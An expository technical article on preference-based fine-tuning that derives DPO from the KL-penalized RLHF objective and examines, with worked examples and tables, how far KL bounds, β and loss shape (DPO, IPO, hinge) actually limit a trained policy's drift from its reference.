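# Do KL-Divergence Bounds Predict What a Policy Does in Preference-Based Fine-Tuning?

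## From a KL penalty to a loss on preference pairs

Preference-based fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and supervised fine-tuning has taught it to imitate good answers to prompts. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more probable. Human raters judged the answers in early work. Lambert reports in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that a strong language model judges them in most current work.

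The model that enters this stage already writes fluently, and training that optimizes too strongly for the preference signal can damage that fluency. Developers therefore try to keep the new model close to the old one. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers can derive upper bounds on this divergence under certain assumptions, but they disagree about how much those bounds predict about an actual trained model.

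Much of the disagreement concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Training for the open models Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, still included a stage of DPO or a close relative, though Lambert regards DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. DPO's derivation starts from an objective with an explicit KL penalty and ends with a loss that has none.

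### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a fixed model that serves as both the starting point for training and the baseline for measuring distance. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model.

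A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of these responses, while *online* training samples new ones from the policy as it changes.

To get from choices to something a computer can optimize, most of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

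P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time. The model is a simplification because real preferences can run in cycles, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce those preferences.

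The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Comparisons therefore never reveal how good a response is in absolute terms. The derivation of DPO depends on this apparent defect of the data.

### KL divergence in two directions

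The KL divergence of a policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where E_{y∼π} means the average over responses sampled from π. The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*: how many times more probable a response has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise.

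Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and training moves the policy to an even split. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Exchanging the two policies gives a different number:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

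The version that averages over the trained policy's responses is called the *reverse KL*, and "KL divergence" without a qualifier will mean that one. The version that averages over the reference's responses is the *forward KL*. The two can differ greatly. Suppose B had a probability of 0.001 under the reference and training still moves the policy to an even split. The reverse KL rises to 2.76 nats, while the forward KL is 0.69. As the reference probability of B approaches zero, the reverse KL grows without limit and the forward KL settles at ln 2, about 0.693, because the forward KL gives almost no weight to a response the reference almost never produces.

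A real model has too many possible responses to list, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples, and the direction of the divergence determines which policy they must come from. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) centres its analysis on this difference. The reverse KL is an average weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, so estimating it requires responses from that policy, and controlling it during training requires fresh ones as the policy changes. The forward KL needs only samples from the reference, which practitioners can collect once and reuse. In the example with the rare response, a thousand samples from the reference would contain B about once, although the trained policy now produces it half the time.

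In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert estimates the reverse KL divergence by generating responses with the current policy, adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens under the policy and under the reference, and subtracting the second sum from the first.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Then it trains the policy by reinforcement learning to maximize

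J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence: a change that adds one nat of divergence raises J only if it also raises the average reward by more than β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where pure reward maximization could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

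In RLHF, the developer can measure the divergence during training because the policy generates responses throughout. According to Lambert, the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the measured value was too high and lowered it when the value was too low. Developers later moved to a small fixed β, and some 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty altogether.

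The objective has an exact solution, which one can find for each prompt separately. Begin by moving the KL term inside the average:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The reward equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), so the two terms combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

This nearly has the form of a KL divergence between π and whatever stands in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator is no probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one over all responses. Call their sum Z(x):

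Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the result in this compact form. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive because a KL divergence is never negative. The best possible policy is therefore π_r, for which the divergence is zero. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalized. Any other policy falls short of the maximum J by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_r, whereas the original penalty uses the divergence from the reference policy.

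Zhao derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and adds a condition on where it applies. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long response can be extremely small.

The two-response example shows the size of the effect. Let A have reward 0 and B reward 1, so that raters prefer B 73% of the time, and let the reference probabilities again be 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 · e = 1.172, and the optimum gives B a probability of 0.1 · e / 1.172 = 0.232. Other values of β give very different policies from the same preferences:

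| β | Probability of B at the optimum | Log of B's gain relative to A | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 1 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 10 | 2.30 |

The third column is always the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a fairly mild preference multiplies the odds of B against A by e^10, about 22,000. The divergence can hardly rise further in this toy case, because even a policy that always answers B has a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.303 nats, from the reference.

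### Inverting the optimum

For a real model nobody can compute π_r from its formula, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. RLHF approaches the optimum indirectly, through many rounds of sampling and updating. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

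r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

In the example with β = 1, the log density ratio of B is ln(0.232/0.1) = 0.841 and log Z is 0.159, which add up to the original reward of 1. For A the two terms are −0.159 and 0.159, which add up to 0.

By the same inversion, every policy π_θ (θ stands for the model's adjustable weights) is optimal for the reward β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), plus any constant for each prompt. This is the policy's *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that considering only rewards of this form excludes no optimal policy, provided the reference gives every response a positive probability. Each family of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt then contains exactly one reward of this form, and all rewards in the family have the same optimal policy.

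What remains is to put the inverted formula into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The sum over 10^470 responses cancels because comparisons reflect only differences in reward, not its absolute level. The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two models assign to two responses, and we can compute those for any language model.

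Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, and define the *margin*

Δ = [ log π_θ(y_c|x) − log π_θ(y_r|x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_c|x) − log π_ref(y_r|x) ],

which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the observed choice is σ(βΔ). Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, the ordinary way to fit a statistical model to data, means minimizing the average over all pairs of

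L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ).

Training starts with the margin Δ at 0, where the loss is ln 2, and the loss falls as Δ grows. The implementation takes about four lines of code and needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. Other losses keep the margin but change the function applied to it. For example, identity preference optimization (IPO) pulls Δ towards a fixed target.

### What the loss leaves out

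The penalized objective averages over responses sampled from the policy. The DPO loss contains β and the log-ratios of the responses in the training pairs, but no KL term. The policy generates no responses during training, so training doesn't produce an estimate of the reverse KL.

Often the policy would not have produced the responses in its preference pairs. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the reference policy. But they expected developers to reuse public datasets, and in their summarization experiment the pairs came from a different model with similar training. Where no suitable reference existed, they trained one on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Later practice has gone further, as in a recipe behind Olmo 3 that Lambert describes, where a large model, such as Qwen3-32B, generates the chosen responses and a very small one,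 such as Qwen3-0.6B, generates the rejected ones.

Two policies can have the same DPO loss but very different KL divergences from the reference. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of 0.49 each and a third response, C, a probability of 0.02, and the training data contain only the pair in which A beats B. One policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.10, 0.04 and 0.86. Both make A 2.5 times as probable as B, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss for every β. The KL divergence is 0.09 nats for the first policy and 2.98 for the second. Adding a comparison between A and C would give the two policies different losses, but the loss doesn't depend on C's probability unless C appears in a pair.

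The derivation shows that minimizing the loss yields π_r, the optimum of the penalized objective, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, there are enough comparisons to determine the reward difference between any two responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues state the last condition in their appendix, where they assume "a general non-parametric policy class".

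No neural network satisfies that condition exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the consequences. A network has far fewer weights than there are prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small subset of all possible rewards. When the true reward lies outside that subset, DPO fits one inside it, and which one it fits depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The paper's counterexample has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference, and a policy with one parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons set the first response against the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. The average reward falls below its starting value, even with unlimited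 and error-free preference data. The example shows that this failure is possible, but how often large models come close to it is an empirical question.

Even where the derivation holds, β reflects more than the strength of the KL penalty. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) separates the penalty coefficient from the noisiness of the raters. A given reward gap sways noisier raters less. To account for this, the coefficient in the loss should be the penalty coefficient divided by the noise scale, which the usual formula sets to one. A developer who picks β = 0.1 has therefore set a ratio, and can work out the penalty coefficient only by assuming a noise scale for the raters.

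β is still commonly read as the strength of a KL constraint. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) states that DPO "implicitly incorporates the KL regularization with strength β". Lambert teaches that a large β keeps the policy near the reference and a small β lets it move away. Raheja and Pochhi accept that DPO has an implicit constraint, but say that it holds only at the optimal solution and that nothing enforces it during optimization.

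The β in the loss may not limit how far a real training run moves the policy from its reference. Song and colleagues doubt that it does because a loss on offline data constrains the policy only on the responses that the data represent, and the divergence can be unbounded elsewhere. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL is the wrong distance because it is too weak to stop a policy from drifting towards responses whose quality cannot be judged from the data. Kruzhilov argues that training may never reach the optimum that the theory describes, because β also scales the size of each update and a small β can stall the policy close to where it began.

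## The case that β keeps the policy close

These doubts challenge a position supported by a proof. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) argue that DPO solves the same optimization problem as RLHF, and that the solution cannot lie far from the reference policy. They apply DPO to a language model that has just learned new facts from a set of documents. Because of this argument, they expect DPO to change how the model retrieves those facts without erasing them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) builds on the same idea. If the KL penalty makes learned policies "remain within a neighborhood of the reference model", a theorem about them need only consider policies in that neighbourhood.

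### Comparing the optimum with the reference

The proof compares two values of the penalized objective J. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so its J is just its average reward. The optimum π_r has the highest J of any policy, including the reference:

E_{π_r}[r] − β · KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_{π_ref}[r].

Rearranging gives

KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) ≤ ( E_{π_r}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] ) / β.

The numerator is the *reward gain*. Let R be the difference between the highest and the lowest reward of any response to the prompt. An average reward cannot rise by more than R, so

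KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) ≤ R/β.

Yamamoto and Kawahara derive their bound by comparing the penalty, which is β for each nat of divergence, with the most reward the policy can gain, which is R. The bound therefore contains no term for model size, response length or the number of possible responses.

One can also say exactly how much the first inequality gives away. A policy's shortfall from the maximum J is β times its divergence from π_r, which for the reference is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), a forward KL. Setting this shortfall equal to J(π_r) − J(π_ref) and dividing by β gives

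KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_r) = (reward gain)/β.

The reward gain divided by β is therefore the sum of the reverse and forward divergences, and the bound simply drops the forward one.

The shortfall formula, which both *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) prove, also extends the bound to policies that miss the optimum. For any policy π,

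KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ( E_π[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] ) / β + KL(π ‖ π_r).

If a policy is within one nat of the optimum, its KL divergence from the reference can exceed R/β by at most one nat. The last term drops out when the policy's J is at least as high as the reference's, which can be checked on fresh samples during online training.

### Two sharper limits

The bound R/β uses only the extremes of the reward. A finer argument follows the optimum as the penalty weakens. Write t = 1/β, so that t = 0 gives the reference policy and a larger t gives an optimum further from it. Let E_t and Var_t stand for the mean and variance under the optimum at t. Substituting the formula for the optimum into the definition of KL divergence gives

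KL = t · E_t[r] − log Z(t).

The derivative of log Z(t) is E_t[r], and the derivative of E_t[r] is Var_t(r). When we differentiate the whole expression, the two terms in E_t[r] cancel:

dKL/dt = t · Var_t(r).

The divergence grows only as fast as the variance of the reward permits. If a quantity stays within an interval of length R, its variance is at most R²/4, a maximum that requires half the probability at each end. Integrating t · R²/4 from 0 to 1/β gives

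KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²).

This is smaller than R/β whenever R is less than 8β. In that regime, doubling β cuts the limit to a quarter.

A small divergence is useful because it limits every other change in behaviour. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* includes the standard lemma that if a score always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two policies differ by at most √(KL/2). At 0.111 nats, no such average can move by more than 0.24, whether the score measures accuracy, politeness or anything else about the response. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules out any change. Yamamoto and Kawahara use the same inequality to argue that stored knowledge survives, assuming that the amount stored varies smoothly with the distribution of the model's answers.

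Both R/β and R²/(8β²) grow without limit as β approaches zero, but the divergence itself does not. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, note that as the penalty vanishes the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Those responses keep their proportions to one another, because equal rewards multiply their probabilities equally. If together they have probability p under the reference, each ends up 1/p times as probable as before, and the divergence is log(1/p). The derivative t · Var_t(r) is never negative, so the divergence only rises on its way to this limit. For every β, then,

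KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) ≤ log(1/p).

How useful this ceiling is depends on how finely the reward distinguishes responses. If it only separates right answers from wrong ones and the reference is right one time in ten, then p is 0.1 and the ceiling is 2.3 nats. If it ranks every response differently, there is a single best response, and p is the probability of that exact string under the reference. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses the corresponding limit for one response, whose log-probability cannot rise by more than the log of one over its reference probability. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have a reference probability of one half, that limit is 69 nats.

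### The bounds beside exact values

We can compare all of these limits with the true divergence in the two-response example. Response A has reward 0 and response B has reward 1, so R is 1. The reference probability of B is p.

| p | β | Exact KL (nats) | Reward gain/β | R/β | R²/(8β²) | log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.231 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 1 | 0.125 | 6.91 |
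| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 5.00 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 6.43 | 9.56 | 10 | 12.5 | 6.91 |

With p = 0.5 and β = 1, the variance bound is only about 13% too high, because the reward's variance starts at 0.25, the largest its range permits, and is still 0.197 at the optimum. The bound is much looser when B is rare. With p = 0.001 and the same β, almost every response earns a reward of 0, so the variance is tiny and the optimum barely differs from the reference policy. The bound stays at 0.125 because it depends only on R and β.

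At β = 0.1 the variance bound is worse than R/β because it assumes that the variance stays at its maximum, when it actually falls as the policy concentrates on B. R/β is also a poor guide when p = 0.5, since it gives 10 nats and the true divergence is 0.69. Half of that excess is there because the reference already chooses B half the time, so the reward can rise by only 0.5. Most of the remainder is the forward KL, which is 4.31 nats here because the optimum gives A almost no probability. The ceiling log(1/p) is almost exact.

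With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, R/β is much closer to the actual KL divergence. The reference policy almost never produces B and the optimal policy almost always does, so the reward gain is nearly the full range.

How close can the divergence come to R/β? For a given value of Z, the KL divergence of the optimum is largest when every response has either the lowest or the highest reward. (The divergence is the reference average of u log u divided by Z, minus log Z, where u = exp(r/β). Because u log u is convex, its average is greatest when u takes only its extreme values.) The worst case therefore already appears in an example with two responses, and maximizing over p gives

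largest KL = Z − 1 − log Z, where Z = (R/β) / (1 − e^(−R/β)).

For R/β = 1, the worst-case divergence is 0.123 nats, so R²/(8β²) is nearly the best possible bound there. For R/β = 10, the worst case is 6.70 nats, which occurs when p is about 0.0004. For larger ratios, it approaches R/β − 1 − log(R/β). So the simple bound has the right order of magnitude, but the divergence gets near it only if the best responses are so rare under the reference that the reward can barely make them dominant.

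### The range of an unseen reward

A developer who trains with DPO knows β but not R, and has to infer R from the preferences through the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer the best response to the worst 99 times out of 100, then

R = log(0.99/0.01) = log 99 = 4.6,

and at β = 0.1 the bound R/β is 46 nats. The variance bound is 264.

A divergence of 46 nats is very large. Aminian and colleagues quote an earlier result that best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, moves the policy at most log N − 1 + 1/N nats from the reference. Reaching 46 nats that way would take more than 10^20 draws per prompt. So at the DPO paper's default β, the guarantee permits almost any behaviour unless the ceiling log(1/p) is low.

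Kruzhilov showed that the β in the loss mixes the penalty coefficient with the noisiness of the raters, but this does not change R/β. Noisier raters produce less lopsided preferences, so the inferred range R shrinks by the same factor as β. R also grows slowly with the odds. A preference of 999 to 1 gives R = 6.9 and a bound of 69 nats, about 50% more than for 99 to 1.

It is harder to know which preference is the most lopsided, because R covers every possible response to the prompt, including those that no rater has seen. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 99 to 1 and B to C by 99 to 1. The reward differences add up, so R is 9.2 and the bound is 92 nats, although no observed preference is more extreme than 99 to 1. The implied odds of A against C are 9,801 to 1, and a developer would need thousands of ratings of that pair to check them. If raters would always prefer a sensible answer to gibberish,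 which is also a possible response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference and there is no finite bound.

### A bound for the DPO policy itself

So far the bounds concern the optimum of the penalized objective. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, go further and bound the policy that DPO learns from a finite dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum satisfies KL ≤ 1/β, as above. For the learned policy they obtain

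KL(π_DPO ‖ π_ref) ≤ 1/β + Λ_P · U · d_P / (S_P · β · n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs and d_P the number of features that the policy uses. Λ_P is large when the pairs reveal little about some combination of features. U and S_P are constants that reflect how strongly the policy can weight its features. The second term is the price of estimating the optimum from data, and it falls to zero as n grows. The result requires the following:

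- There are finitely many prompts and responses, and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response and lies between 0 and 1. Both the features and the weights have bounded size.
- The policy is *log-linear*: it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed vector of features with length at most 1 and θ is a vector of weights with length at most B.
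- The reference policy belongs to the same log-linear class.
- The policy's features can express anything the reward's features can, which ensures that the class contains the optimum.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.
- The dataset is large enough. The required size grows as β shrinks and as the pairs cover the features less well.

These conditions fill some of the gaps in the basic argument. The class contains the optimum, so the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe cannot occur, and the error term accounts for limited data. Much of the closeness also comes from the conditions themselves, because the cap on the weights keeps any two policies in the class within 4B nats of each other whatever the training data. The result therefore does not contradict proofs that DPO's divergence can be unbounded in wider classes.

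Large language models fit these conditions poorly because they learn their features during training and have a great many of them. Nika and colleagues note that n is usually smaller than the dimension for such models, so the second term is not a small correction. Its constants may also be large. In a parallel theorem for sequences of decisions, where Nika and colleagues give the corresponding constants explicitly, the ratio of U to S_P grows roughly as e^(3B).

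The second term's dependence on β is also in some doubt. The paper's main theorem bounds DPO's shortfall in the penalized objective by a term proportional to d_P/(βn). The shortfall equals β times the divergence from the optimum, so the theorem implies an error in the divergence proportional to d_P/(β²n), whereas the KL bound has d_P/(βn). At β = 0.1 the two differ by a factor of ten. Both vanish as n grows, so the conclusion for unlimited data still holds.

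### Bounded rewards and a policy at the optimum

The view therefore claims that if rewards span a range R and training reaches the optimum, β caps the divergence at R/β, and often at much less. The first condition is mild. Aminian and colleagues point out that a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has only finitely many possible responses, so some response attains the highest reward. If every reward is finite, the range is finite too, but it could be any size. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* names the assumption of bounded rewards as the main limitation of its results.

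The second condition requires, first, that DPO and RLHF share an optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that they do so only when the RLHF optimum makes each chosen response more probable than the rejected one. The optimum may fail to do this because it shifts the reference's log-odds between the two responses only by their reward difference divided by β. For a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the shift is 10, so the optimum still favours the rejected response if the reference makes it more than e^10 times as probable as the chosen one.

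This limits what a policy can achieve by staying close to a poor reference, but the KL bound still holds. The Bradley–Terry model determines how much the log-odds change from the reference, not their final value. Under the conditions of DPO's derivation, minimizing the loss recovers that change whichever response the optimum favours.

The remaining question is whether training stops at the optimum. The general inequality includes a penalty that grows with a policy's distance from π_r, and nobody can measure that distance in a real model without knowing π_r. Yamamoto and Kawahara accept the point. They write that their bound "controls the ideal" policy, while the learned one can overshoot it "when trained too long", and they attribute a late fall in accuracy in their own experiments to this overshooting.

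## What each preference loss limits

How far a policy can overshoot depends partly on the shape of the loss. Training can always lower some losses by increasing the margin Δ, while others reach their minimum at a finite margin.

### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats DPO and related losses as one family. Each loss averages f(βΔ) over the training pairs, and the losses differ only in f. Every f slopes downwards at zero, so training starts by raising the margin. How the margin changes later depends on the shape of f away from zero.

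| Method | f(βΔ) | Where the loss stops falling |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) | Nowhere |
| IPO (squared) | (βΔ − 1)² | At Δ = 1/β, after which it rises |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | At Δ = 1/β, after which it stays at zero |

SLiC is short for sequence likelihood calibration. The hinge is only part of the original method, which also has a supervised term.

The scale of β in these formulas varies between papers. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, sets the target margin at 1/(2β), half the target in the table. A β of 0.1 in Tang and colleagues' version of IPO therefore corresponds to 0.05 in the original. The IPO figures below use the original scale unless they come from an experiment that used Tang and colleagues' version.

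Take a single pair at β = 0.1, and suppose that raters prefer A to B with probability p. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the logistic loss has its minimum where the predicted log-odds equal the true ones. For DPO that means

Δ = log( p/(1 − p) ) / β.

For IPO, average the squared loss over the two possible labels:

p · (Δ − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p) · (−Δ − 1/(2β))².

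The minimum is at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β). The hinge loss has its minimum at Δ = 1/β for any p between one half and one, because increasing Δ up to that point lowers the loss on the majority's labels more than it raises the loss on the minority's.

| How often A wins | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO | Best margin, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 10 |
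| 100% | infinite | 5 | 10 or more |

Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds scale itself. On that scale, a change from 99% to 99.9% is as large as one from 50% to 91%, although few people would care equally about the two. The hinge loss has the opposite fault because it requires the same margin for a 60% preference as for a 99% one.

IPO has a known limit on R in the bound R/β, so R doesn't have to be inferred as it does for DPO. Azar and colleagues derive IPO from the usual penalized objective, using as the reward the average probability that a response beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the training responses. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so R is at most 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum is then at most 10 nats from the reference, or 6.7 by the sharper worst-case formula. At β = 1, the sharper formula gives a limit of about 0.12 nats.

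This guarantee holds only if the training responses cover everything the reference policy can produce. Like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. In Azar and colleagues' example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss.

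The best margin also does not depend on how good the reference already is. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and the reference already produces A nine times as often as B. At β = 0.1, DPO still adds 22 to the log-odds, which makes A about 31 billion times as probable as B. IPO adds 4, for odds of about 490 to 1. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this result for losses that compare the two density ratios in this way. If such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference already matches the raters. Hu et al. call a policy good if it gives responses probabilities in proportion to the raters' choices. A developer who wants the better answer every time would not count the sharpening as damage, but it still moves the policy away from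 a reference that already matched the raters.

### When preferences look deterministic

The infinite entry for DPO is the basis of Azar and colleagues' main criticism. If A always beats B, the reward difference is infinite, as it was for gibberish, and B has probability zero at DPO's optimum for any β. In their two-response example with a uniform reference, A has probability σ(1/(2β)) at IPO's optimum, which is 0.62 at β = 1 and approaches one half as β grows.

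Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but a dataset with few labels per pair can make them look so. If 80% of raters would prefer response A to response B, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. With only one label, the loss is the same as if one response always won. That label will favour B one time in five, and DPO's optimum then gives zero probability to A, the response that most raters prefer.

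Hu and colleagues note that some public datasets have one pair and one label for each prompt. They show that the DPO loss on such data can reach its minimum regardless of the reference. As the rejected response's probability falls to zero, the margin goes to infinity for any fixed positive probability of the chosen response. So the minimum does not determine where the probability removed from the rejected response should go.

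Deterministic labels don't always produce the infinite margin. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. The three margins must sum to zero, and DPO's best policy leaves them all at zero. If A beats C instead, the responses have a consistent order, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Azar and colleagues trained small policies on that ordered dataset for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always producing the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference when β was larger. At β = 1, IPO's optimum for these three pairs gives the responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

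Language-model data resemble the ordered case more than the cycle, because a typical response appears in only one pair, which it either wins or loses. Azar and colleagues add that in a large space of responses, many will never win a comparison because the data contain so few of them. DPO's optimum assigns zero probability to the responses that never win, based on very little evidence.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem because practitioners regularize its reward model. The reward model is fitted to the same labels, and the best-fitting rewards are also infinite, but regularization makes the model underfit and return finite rewards. The range R is then finite, and R/β applies. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

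### What keeps real training from the infinite margin

DPO works well in practice, so something must stop real policies from collapsing in this way. One possible reason is that a network shares its parameters across prompts. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 prompts, each with one formal and one casual response, and raters might prefer the formal response on 80% of them. A policy with a single adjustable weight for formality cannot fit every label. Its best margin at β = 0.1 is log 4/β, or about 14, the same as if it had seen many labels for one pair. A policy that can memorize each prompt separately has an infinite best margin on all 1,000. Large models fall between these extremes, and they move towards memorization as they train on the same data repeatedly.

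Developers can also intervene in the labels. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, which changes the loss for a pair to

−(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ).

The best margin is now log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which follows from a result Wills and colleagues prove. This margin is finite but not small. At β = 0.1, it is 22 for ε = 0.1 and 46 for ε = 0.01.

Early stopping works because the logistic loss flattens. If gradient descent acted directly on the margin, then after training for a time s, measured as learning rate times steps, the margin would satisfy

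e^(βΔ) + βΔ = 1 + β²s.

Once βΔ is large, doubling the length of training adds only about (log 2)/β to the margin, or about 7 at β = 0.1. The margin has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that any ordinary training run ends at a finite value.

Hu and colleagues accept that limits of this kind, including early stopping, weight decay, dropout and finite network capacity, explain why DPO policies still reflect the reference in practice, and more strongly at larger β. But these limits break the derivation's assumption of an unrestricted policy. In a two-response example with β = 1 and a uniform reference, Hu and colleagues show that RLHF minimizes KL(π‖π_r), where π_r is the optimal policy, while DPO minimizes KL(π_r‖π). Both divergences are zero at π_r, so the two methods have the same solution without constraints, but a constraint that excludes π_r generally leads them to different policies.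 In their three-response experiment with the same weight penalty added to both methods, the distance between the trained policies grew as the penalty increased.

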